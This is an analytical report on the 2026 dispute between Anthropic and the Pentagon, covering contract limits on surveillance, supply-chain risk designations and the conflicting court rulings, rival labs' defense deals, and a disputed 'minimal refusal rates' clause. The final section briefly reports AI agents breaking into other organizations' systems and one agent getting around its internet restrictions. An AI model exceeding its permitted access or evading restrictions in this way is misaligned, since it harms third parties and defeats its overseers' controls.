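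Bullock was puzzled that DoD had accepted this language just after punishing Anthropic for requesting something very similar. One explanation is that DoD cared most about who would interpret the limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how DoD used the technology, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept. DoD may also have been more willing to trust OpenAI than Anthropic, whose chief executive had spent weeks criticizing DoD's position. The public can't tell which explanation is right without the full contract.

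### Google's and xAI's terms

Google and xAI have published nothing comparable. xAI had signed a contract for classified networks by early March, and Google signed one in April. In May, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, accepted "lawful operational use", a phrase close to Hegseth's clause. Neither Google nor xAI has said publicly that it won anything like OpenAI's March amendment.

They may have done so privately, since OpenAI asked DoD to give every lab the same terms it got. Hegseth said other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but he said this while pressing Anthropic to give in, so it is poor evidence of what those vendors eventually signed.

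### An example: bought data on Americans

Carson tested OpenAI's March wording with a hypothetical case in which a DoD office buys phone location records and travel bookings for everyone in Tulsa, and an analyst asks a model who visited a certain mosque and then booked a trip to New York. By thezvi's account, this is close to the issue that finally divided Anthropic and DoD. He reports that Anthropic became willing to allow some work under FISA but refused to analyze large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans, and that DoD insisted on this analysis while offering concessions elsewhere.

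DoD considers at least some collection of commercial data on Americans legal. The Intercept reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency bought Americans' phone location data without a warrant, and that DoD told Senator Ron Wyden the agency's lawyers had approved. Yet Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security work, told a member of the public that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to gather or analyze commercial data at scale. If OpenAI can be wrong about what is lawful, the phrase "all lawful purposes" is a poor description of what it agreed to in its contract.

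Anthropic's 2025 terms would probably forbid the query, since it searches a whole city's records to pick out people who visited a place of worship. DoD could reply that a single question isn't mass surveillance, and the contract's full definition of that term, if it had one, isn't public. Anthropic wouldn't see the prompt and couldn't block it. Only the model's training or a superior who took the contract seriously could stop the analyst.

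If Anthropic had accepted DoD's demand, the analyst would need only a lawyer's opinion that the purchase and the search were legal. Anthropic would have no contractual grounds to object, even if it somehow found out.

OpenAI's February wording prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information" and cites directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. DoD could argue that records for sale aren't private, or that a suspected link to a foreign group both gives the query a foreign intelligence purpose and constrains the monitoring. The query could therefore go ahead under the contract, unless OpenAI's classifiers blocked it and DoD accepted the result.

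The March amendment forbids the query on an ordinary reading, since the analyst is deliberately using purchased data to find out where Americans went. Carson, playing a hostile DoD lawyer, showed how to get around it. FISA defines electronic surveillance in terms of intercepting communications, so he would argue that studying purchased records isn't "surveillance." He would also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest watching somebody over time, but the analyst has asked only one question about the past. An intelligence agency such as the NSA would still need a separate agreement, but another DoD office might not. Even so, the amendment gives OpenAI a much better reason to program its classifiers to refuse, and a refusal would at least force DoD to make Carson's argument to the company before the analyst got an answer.

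Google and SpaceX accepted the phrase "lawful operational use", which contains no exception for purchased data. Unless their unpublished terms add one, a DoD lawyer's approval would be enough to permit a query of that data.

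## What the government can do to a lab that refuses

A customer who can't agree on terms with a supplier normally buys from another one. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help DoD switch suppliers if it didn't want Claude with Anthropic's two bans. But within a week of Anthropic's refusal, the government had gone much further. It had told every federal agency to drop the company, told military contractors not to do business with it, and designated it a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

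### Losing the contract

The government's mildest sanction is to end the contract. Standard federal contracts let it do this for its own convenience, and DoD does not have to exercise the options in a prototype agreement. DoD canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's direct loss was small because DoD had initially committed only about $2 million of the advertised $200 million.

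No court has questioned this power. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, wrote that DoD is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her orders never required DoD to use Claude.

Debarment is a harsher but still routine step that shuts a company out of new contracts across the government. Contractors also can't give a debarred company a subcontract above $45,000, except for off-the-shelf commercial products. Officials normally have to notify the company and hear its answer before debarring it. The government didn't try to debar Anthropic. Debarment is mainly for companies that have committed fraud or performed badly, and declining a new contract term is neither.

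### The president's order

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, in a Truth Social post that cited no statute. He gave DoD and other heavy users six months to phase it out. If Anthropic wasn't helpful during that time, he said, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with "major civil and criminal consequences".

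Agencies began to obey within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected an internal request to use Claude. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Most of these agencies were not involved in the dispute about surveillance and weapons, so a lab in a dispute with one department can lose its other federal customers too.

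In court, the government described these decisions as "internal IT housekeeping". Judge Lin disagreed and ruled that DoD and eight other agencies had acted unlawfully by carrying out a punishment for Anthropic's speech without giving the company a hearing. Five other agencies won on this point because they had taken only interim steps.

The judge did reject Anthropic's argument that the president had no power to issue such an order, because the company hadn't shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. A president who had a better motive and followed procedure more carefully might therefore be able to bar a lab from the whole government.

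### The boycott and the first designation

A little over an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth announced on X that, "effective immediately", no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". This was potentially the most dangerous sanction. Amazon, for example, sells cloud services to DoD and runs Anthropic's models. Under a literal reading of the order, it would have had to choose between DoD and Anthropic.

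The government's lawyers later conceded that no law authorized this ban, but they refused to agree to an injunction against it, and Hegseth never withdrew it. Judge Lin noted that DoD could have enforced it quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

The formal designation that followed, under Section 3252 of Title 10, was narrower. That section lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. Congress created the power in the 2011 defense authorization act because it worried that a globalized computer industry had left DoD open to attack through its suppliers. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage such a system, plant harmful functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it. It does not allow the Secretary to exclude a company from other agencies' work, or to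 stop contractors from dealing with that company on unrelated business.

Emil Michael, DoD's negotiator in the talks, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He dated it March 2, one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Hegseth didn't have a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, which DoD's regulations call for. He was also supposed to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters to the committees discussed none.

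The government's explanation also changed during the lawsuit. In mid-March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might well shut off or alter Claude around the time of a military operation. A week later, after Anthropic explained that it couldn't reach a deployed model, he wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summer, the government said it feared that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. DoD tests each new version before using it, and Judge Lin observed that many other software suppliers could also slip something harmful into an update.

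On August 27, she set the designation aside. She ruled that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms, however stubbornly, isn't an adversary planning sabotage. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In his memo, Michael partly attributed the higher risk to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which is unusually direct evidence of motive. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. But DoD had accepted the two bans for two years, and nobody there had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

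### The second designation

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic on March 3 under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The act's provision in section 4713 of Title 41 lets an agency head exclude an information technology supplier that poses a supply-chain risk. Challenges under this law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on the same day.

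On April 8, the court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of a court managing DoD's AI purchases during a war. The second designation therefore stayed in force, even though Judge Lin had suspended the first with a preliminary injunction in March.

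On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld it two to one. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. The company's good intentions made no difference, because the law applies to what a supplier does to the product, whatever its reasons.

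The majority cited government users' requests that Claude had refused and the dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's conclusion that DoD could reasonably fear a "critical defense system" built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

The factual basis for this fear was fairly thin. The best-known refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had already fixed or nearly fixed them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account, reports that the government had also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply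 updates. Judge Lin had written that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two bans. Both courts can be right, since a company that can't change the current model could still train the next one to refuse.

The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, made the best case for the majority's reading in its brief to the court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology, or attach conditions to it, can endanger an operation without intending any sabotage. That risk is a good reason for DoD to stop relying on Claude, but a weaker reason to treat the company as a security threat, because DoD could have just stopped buying from it.

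DoD answers that it also got Claude through contractors such as Palantir, so canceling its own agreement with Anthropic wouldn't have removed Claude from their products. Michael didn't make this argument in his memo, and Judge Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude.

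Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, which describe hostile or deceptive acts. Judges often assume that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things similar to the specific ones listed. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor with a lawful restriction that DoD dislikes must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

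Her reading seems closer to what Congress intended, since a lawmaker worried about a supplier's usage policy would be unlikely to have begun with sabotage. But the majority's reading does have support in the text, because Congress wrote "any person" where the older law had "an adversary" and chose a more neutral verb than "subvert".

### Where the two rulings conflict

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
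|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Final catch-all | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
| Do Anthropic's restrictions qualify? | No | Yes, by 2–1 |
| Did DoD retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first? | Yes | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
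| Were milder measures available? | DoD never seriously considered them | Hegseth could reasonably reject them |
| Position in November 2026 | Set aside, with a permanent injunction | In force |

The wording explains why the courts could disagree about whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the D.C. Circuit described the older law as narrower and accepted that Judge Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive.

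The courts disagreed about free speech even though both were applying the same First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit found that DoD had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and DoD had kept negotiating after Amodei published his criticisms. Judge Lin thought the continued negotiations supported the opposite conclusion. If Michael was still trying to sign a contract with Anthropic the day after the designation, he presumably didn't think the company was a saboteur.

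The courts were also judging different actions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the decision to exclude Claude from DoD's supply chain, and Anthropic's refusal may be enough to explain that decision. The refusal doesn't explain why Hegseth told contractors to stop all business with the company, including work unrelated to the military. That order gave DoD no extra protection, so Judge Lin's view that Hegseth wanted to make an example of Anthropic explains it better.

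They also differed on the right to a hearing. Judge Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's own earlier decisions, including one about Hesai, a Chinese company that DoD had listed as a "Chinese military company". In that case, the court wouldn't presume that a chance to respond beforehand would have made no difference, but in Anthropic's case the majority decided that it would have made none.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic claims that the majority turned a law against "hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic also cites the conflict with earlier rulings on hearings. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials backed the request. The administration opposed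 it on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. That argument is hard to reconcile with a ruling that extends the law to restrictions a supplier openly builds into its own product.

In the California case, the government appealed the March preliminary injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. A later National Law Review alert for contractors reported no further action since Judge Lin granted a permanent injunction.

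### Forcing a lab to supply, or to stop

The measures described so far push a lab away from the government, but on February 24, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions.

The president's central power under the Defense Production Act of 1950 is to require companies to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defense and to fill them before other orders. A company that willfully disobeys can face a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible can face up to a year in prison.

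This power probably would not have given Hegseth what he wanted. The Commerce Department's rules under the act let a company reject an order for a product it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that a Claude without the two bans was a product it had never sold, and that its usage policy was one of its regular terms. DoD could have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract. That reply would be much weaker if DoD also wanted Anthropic to retrain the model to refuse less, because the company would then have to make something new.

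Hegseth didn't carry out the threat, so no court has decided the question. But the threat damaged his case for the designations. Judge Lin pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to use the act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, days before he declared it a danger to national security. If a court allowed this use of the act, it would be the clearest form of state direction on this list, because the lab could no longer avoid the government's terms by giving up government money.

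The government can also restrict a lab's sales to other customers. The Commerce Department can use export controls to limit which foreign customers receive American technology, for national security or foreign policy reasons, whether or not the company has government contracts. In June 2026, its restrictions on two Anthropic models led the company to switch off both models for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. For those two models, this had a wider effect than anything DoD did. The restrictions came during Anthropic's lawsuits, but the timing alone doesn't show that the department was punishing the company. Still, a lab deciding whether to defy DoD would have to consider that the same president controls both departments.

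### What Anthropic lost

On March 5, DoD's chief information officer gave the whole department 180 days, until about September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. DoD has since said that it stopped using them, including in the Maven targeting system. But Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as saying on CNBC on November 20 that DoD wasn't using Claude for "war activities" or "supply chain activities", which leaves room for other uses.

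He also explained the designation by saying that Anthropic forbids using its software for "battlefield management" and weapons development. According to the court record, however, Anthropic was insisting only on its two bans by the time the talks broke down.

The removal was awkward for DoD too. Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months, and during that time the military used Claude to support its operations in the war with Iran. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on its Mythos model. Judge Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of DoD, then began using the model.

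Contractors have to keep Claude out of their government work. A standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, forbids them to provide or use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract", and many have received requests to certify that they comply. The National Law Review points out that nobody is sure which uses this covers. A contractor might, for example, use Claude in its accounting software, or inside another company's product that all its staff share. Some may decide it's safer to remove Claude entirely, and Anthropic would then also lose commercial work that the law never covered.

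Anthropic's clearest estimate of its losses is a forecast from the California case, which assumed that all the sanctions took full effect. The company expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other DoD-related customers, and expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". It has since claimed billions in missed business, but Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper report, stresses that this is the company's own assessment and not an amount awarded by a court.

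The documented losses are much smaller. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers and some investors contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Defense contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. Worried customers can still renew, though, so their inquiries don't prove lost sales. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus about delayed purchases don't prove losses either, since companies list possible harms there partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

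Investors don't seem to have been deterred. The D.C. Circuit noted reports that Anthropic's valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. On November 19, the company raised $81.3 billion in its share sale, the most any company had ever raised that way, according to Adevărul. The shares closed 17% above the offer price, then lost much of that gain before trading opened the next day. The price was already falling when Michael appeared on CNBC that morning.

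Judge Lin warned against treating Anthropic's success as proof that the sanctions were harmless, because her injunction had blocked them since March 26. She is right about the boycott, which lasted less than four weeks. But the section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout, and Anthropic's sales still grew enormously. The company could evidently survive exclusion from DoD's supply chain, but nobody knows whether it could have survived if Amazon and every other military supplier had been forced to stop doing business with it.

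### The price of refusing after the appeal

Anthropic refused DoD, kept its two bans and went on to a record share sale, so a lab can refuse and survive. But Anthropic was unusually well placed to do so because it earned very little from government work, its commercial sales were growing fast, and it could afford long lawsuits in two courts. A smaller lab might have given in before the first hearing. SpaceX, which owns xAI and gets a fifth of its revenue from the US government, would have far more to lose in a similar dispute.

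The appeal ruling makes refusal riskier for all the labs. In February, a lab could reasonably have thought that Hegseth was bluffing, since no law had obviously been written for such a designation. Unless the full court changes the result, the next lab has to assume that he can carry out the threat and win in court without showing that the lab had bad intentions. Trade associations representing government contractors had already told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

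The ruling's reach is uncertain. The National Law Review analysis suggests that DoD could designate a company merely for being able to cut off customers who don't pay or to send out software updates. This is probably too pessimistic in practice. The Secretary still has to find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures aren't reasonably available, and DoD would have little software left if it excluded every company that issues updates. But the D.C. Circuit readily accepted those findings from Hegseth, so requiring them may not protect a company that DoD wants to punish.

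The ruling also gives labs a reason to avoid technical safeguards. Katsas relied on the fact that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training. A ban written only into a contract gives DoD less reason to fear that a system will fail. OpenAI's agreement for classified networks does include a technical safeguard, classifiers that OpenAI runs itself. DoD accepted this arrangement, so it has no present reason to object. If OpenAI and DoD disagree about what the classifiers should block, OpenAI will have more control over its product than Anthropic had, and DoD will have a stronger argument that OpenAI is manipulating the product.

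## Whether defense demand changes what labs build and how fast

On May 1, 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting its exclusion in court, DoD announced that seven companies had agreed to put their AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Later that day, Breaking Defense reported, the office of DoD's technology chief, Emil Michael, posted on X that Oracle had joined too. Some accounts therefore list seven companies and others eight.

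Of the eight companies, only Google, OpenAI and SpaceX are frontier labs. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle build models too, but TechSpot points out that they also run the secure clouds on which the models depend. Nvidia offered Nemotron, its family of open models for building agents. Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs, had not yet released a model. When the deal was announced, some of the companies had active contracts while others were still waiting for one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*. DoD did not disclose what it would pay, and OpenAI said that its part of the announcement was just the agreement it had made earlier in the year.

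DoD wanted several suppliers so that it would not depend on one again. In *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, officials promised a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". Michael later said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that he worried the one model DoD had chosen might have fallen behind the frontier.

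### Seven months to replace Claude

On February 27, Hegseth gave DoD six months to stop using Anthropic's products, but no replacement was ready. According to thezvi, OpenAI and xAI signed contracts for classified work soon after the break with Anthropic, but neither had a model that could run on classified systems yet.

On September 10, Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He said the work on Palantir's Maven system had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. On October 5, more than five weeks after Hegseth's deadline, an official told the BBC that DoD "has ceased" using Anthropic's products. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which carries the BBC's report, also cites several people who said staff had used Claude as recently as the week before, including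 in operations against Iran.

It is unclear from Michael's remarks what the 90% measured. If he was counting systems or users, the remaining 10% could still have included some of the most important work. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael had led the fight against Anthropic, so he is hardly impartial. A former senior defense official told the BBC that there had been concern about moving to OpenAI and other tools.

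Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, took the delay as a sign that these models are "not just plug and play". Although she is right that the move was slow, DoD made most of it during a war, so switching was difficult but feasible.

### Bargaining with a buyer that has alternatives

A lab can insist on a limit only if DoD would rather accept the limit than do without the lab's model. Suppose DoD values Claude at 100, in any unit, and the next-best model at 90. When Claude is the only model on the classified networks, DoD loses the full 100 if it loses Claude. Once DoD can get the other model, it loses only the difference of 10, plus the burden of switching. If that burden is 30, Anthropic can insist on any limit that reduces Claude's value to DoD by less than 40. If the second model is already running and staff already know how to use it, the burden falls toward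 zero and Anthropic's bargaining power falls from 40 to about 10.

DoD has been working to make switching models easier. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth ordered program managers to buy AI systems with open, modular designs, so that another company could replace one component without help from the main contractor. If Maven were built this way, changing its model would be much easier than it was in 2026.

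The labs would have more power if they all insisted on the same limit, because DoD could not escape it by switching labs. But they negotiate separately, and OpenAI believed that antitrust law stopped it from discussing terms with Anthropic. Each lab therefore has to guess what the others will accept, and a lab that expects its rivals to give in has less reason to hold out. Valinsky thinks the May agreements could also give the administration leverage over Anthropic.

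DoD's several suppliers don't necessarily get identical terms. Michael told CNBC that guardrails are "negotiable" with all the companies, which have different views on them. A source told the Los Angeles Times that Nvidia's agreement commits DoD to using the company's models consistently with civil liberties, constitutional rights and applicable law. This term barely constrains DoD, since the law and the Constitution bind it anyway. One would expect an easily replaced supplier to get roughly this kind of term.

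Other facts favor the labs. With only three frontier labs on the list, losing even one more would hurt DoD. New suppliers would take time to bring in because they need cleared staff and facilities, and Anthropic's own facility clearance took 18 months. A breakthrough at one lab could also make the 10-point gap in the example much larger. DoD had already blacklisted Anthropic when the company unveiled Mythos, its model for finding security flaws, but one source told the BBC that Pentagon staff kept using Anthropic's tools, including Mythos models, during the dispute. According to Freedom Bunker, Michael described Mythos in May as "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle.

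A lab that loses DoD as a customer can also keep other government customers if the courts protect it. On October 27, Anthropic announced an agreement with the General Services Administration that gives federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount on Claude, with no minimum purchase. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports the company's claim that weekly use of Claude for Government had grown about eightfold since February. Nobody has independently verified that figure, but the agreement shows that not every federal buyer shared DoD's position.

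Competition among suppliers makes it harder for a lab to keep limits on how its model is used, unless the model can do something the others can't. This gives a lab that cares about limits a reason to stay ahead in capability, which adds to race pressure. Anthropic could keep its limits partly because customers wanted what it was building.

### Military versions of commercial models

In September 2026, Vincent described the models that DoD was introducing as "military-tuned". The officials she interviewed talked about using them, but none explained how they were tuned. The phrase could mean that a lab had trained a model on military material, or just that it had put its ordinary model on a secure server and changed the menus.

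The public descriptions mostly suggest the second. On August 31, DoD added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to GenAI.mil. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* lists chat, files, projects and custom chatbots for ChatGPT Mil, and a choice of reasoning modes and reusable "playbooks" for recurring tasks for Grok. The ChatGPT Mil features are all familiar from the commercial product. Both tools are accredited to handle sensitive but unclassified information. DoD described ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs" but also as "a familiar commercial experience", and the uses it named were planning, policy, logistics and administration. In ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, OpenAI's head of government sales mentions "clear safeguards" and human judgment but no special training.

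Accreditation and packaging take engineers' time, but they don't change what the underlying model can do. There is better, older evidence that labs train models differently for defense customers. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less often when given classified material, and all four 2025 agreements include DoD's hope for "iterative refinement" of frontier models in areas such as intelligence analysis. The classified versions that OpenAI, Google and xAI supply may differ from their commercial models at least as much as Claude Gov differed from Anthropic's.

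The government has also used contracts to influence what models say. In October 2026, DoD told its contracting officers to include terms on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" when they buy language models. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, officials can ask a supplier about its model's training, evaluations and safeguards. The supplier has 15 business days to respond if DoD sends written notice of an answer from the model that seems to break the rules. DoD intends these to be material terms, so a lab could breach its contract by refusing to correct a violation.

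These terms carry out an executive order that covers the whole government, so a lab can't avoid them by selling to civilian agencies. Commercial customers also want accurate answers and honest uncertainty, so the first principle is easy to accept. "Ideological neutrality" is much harder to define, and the official who reads an answer is the first to judge whether it is neutral. A lab could satisfy that official by adjusting only its government version, but keeping two versions costs money, and the lab might find it simpler to change the model that everyone uses. If so, a rule for federal buyers would affect what the public uses without Congress or any court having considered it.

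### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The most direct evidence that DoD wanted a differently trained model is in a contract document that both parties have disowned. The Intercept obtained the document, labeled P00003, through its lawsuit over the labs' contracts. It is an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement and would require OpenAI, among other things, to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". The document doesn't specify which requests DoD expected the models to stop refusing.

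OpenAI said it had never agreed to this language. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the paper looked like an earlier draft from DoD, that OpenAI had rejected the wording and that DoD had agreed to remove it.

There were reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing DoD confirmed that the paper was the signed and executed contract.

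Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said DoD needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to Michael, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" in the records. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the paper was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

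DoD's eventual denial was narrower than OpenAI's. A spokesman said the phrase "does not appear in any active" contract with the company. That would still be true if a signed version had contained the phrase and a later amendment had replaced it. OpenAI's amendment of February 27 has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text under it.

The draft explanation is plausible. Government offices do sometimes release the wrong documents, and OpenAI would be taking a serious risk by flatly denying a clause it had signed. But DoD could have ended the argument by producing the right document, and the lawyer's change of mind doesn't explain why several people had treated the wrong one as final.

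OpenAI acknowledges that DoD proposed the wording, so the dispute is over whether the company accepted it. If OpenAI struck out the clause and kept the contract, then a lab could still refuse at least one demand about how its model behaves, which would be some evidence against the idea that DoD dictates what labs build.

Safety specialist Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. The phrase may also have a more innocent meaning, since an intelligence analyst may need a summary of a terrorist group's bomb-making manual, which a consumer chatbot would sensibly refuse to write. But the clause was not limited to such cases, and a model that almost never refuses would also help with requests that a lab has good reason to block. Either way, DoD was asking for a special version of a model that OpenAI was already building for everyone. The request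 would have changed how the model behaved, but not how soon OpenAI trained the next one.

### Thirty days from release

DoD has set a pace for its own use of AI. In his January strategy, Hegseth told CDAO (renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026) to get the newest models to military users within 30 days of public release. He made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary of the strategy, lists the target among its main "acceleration expectations".

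Hegseth also required the intended users of seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to give a first demonstration of them within six months, and CDAO to rank a longer list of AI projects by speed and impact. Continued funding would depend largely on measures of how much people used each system and how much it helped them. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks that AI systems won't fully do what people want.

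The 30 days begin when a lab releases a model, and the lab chooses that date. The target therefore limits the time for security approval, installation and DoD's own testing, which come after release. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive some of DoD's own testing rules, but not an act of Congress. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for military program managers, presents the 30-day requirement alongside binding provisions in the defense authorization act for 2026, which managers must follow regardless of the memo's urgency.

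DoD was slow to get even familiar products onto its network. When it launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini there. They arrived on August 31, almost nine months later (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The delay suggests that the 30-day target will be hard to meet, although it isn't quite a failure to meet it, because installing a new supplier's product takes longer than updating one that is already there.

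One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could do the work of four hours on government systems. The official couldn't connect GenAI.mil to their inbox or use it to build agents. DoD claimed in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the site, so either access varied or DoD and the official meant different things by "agent". Problems like these come from DoD's networks and security rules, so a smarter model wouldn't fix them. DoD has little to gain from hurrying a lab's next training run while its staff can't fully use the latest model.

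### Who sets the pace of training

In his strategy, Hegseth mostly treats commercial AI as the cause of the military race. He wrote that the race was "fueled by" the accelerating pace of private companies, and he planned to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars investors were already putting into AI computing. A department that plans this way is trying to keep up with the labs. It would still benefit if they went faster, but its contracts pay for very little of what speeds them up.

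DoD can add race pressure indirectly, without giving any orders. Michael explained the need for several models by saying that the leader changes every month, "maybe every week". A lab that hears this from a customer knows it could lose its place if it falls behind, and the 30-day criterion favors suppliers with something new to install. But businesses also switch models when a better one appears, and they spend far more, so DoD's demand probably pushes labs in the same direction as the market, but much less strongly.

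Defense demand did lead OpenAI to rush at least one contract. Biddle quotes Altman calling the February agreement for classified networks "definitely rushed". Its terms included limits on surveillance that OpenAI had to strengthen three days later.

The government has also slowed a lab down. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that the Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models lasted from June 12 to June 30, 2026. The controls came from a regulator rather than a defense customer, and they affected sales of finished models, not the training of new ones.

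The labs' own decisions to stop training are a better test of who controls the pace. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), held back its largest planned run of that kind until August 28. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organizations' systems, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after an agent got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India.

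The companies made these decisions themselves, under a government that did not want AI to slow down. Michael had publicly dismissed a warning about AI from an Anthropic researcher that September (Constantin 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). President Trump said on September 26 that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI. OpenAI paused anyway, in the same month that DoD was trying to finish moving its classified work from Claude to OpenAI's models and others.

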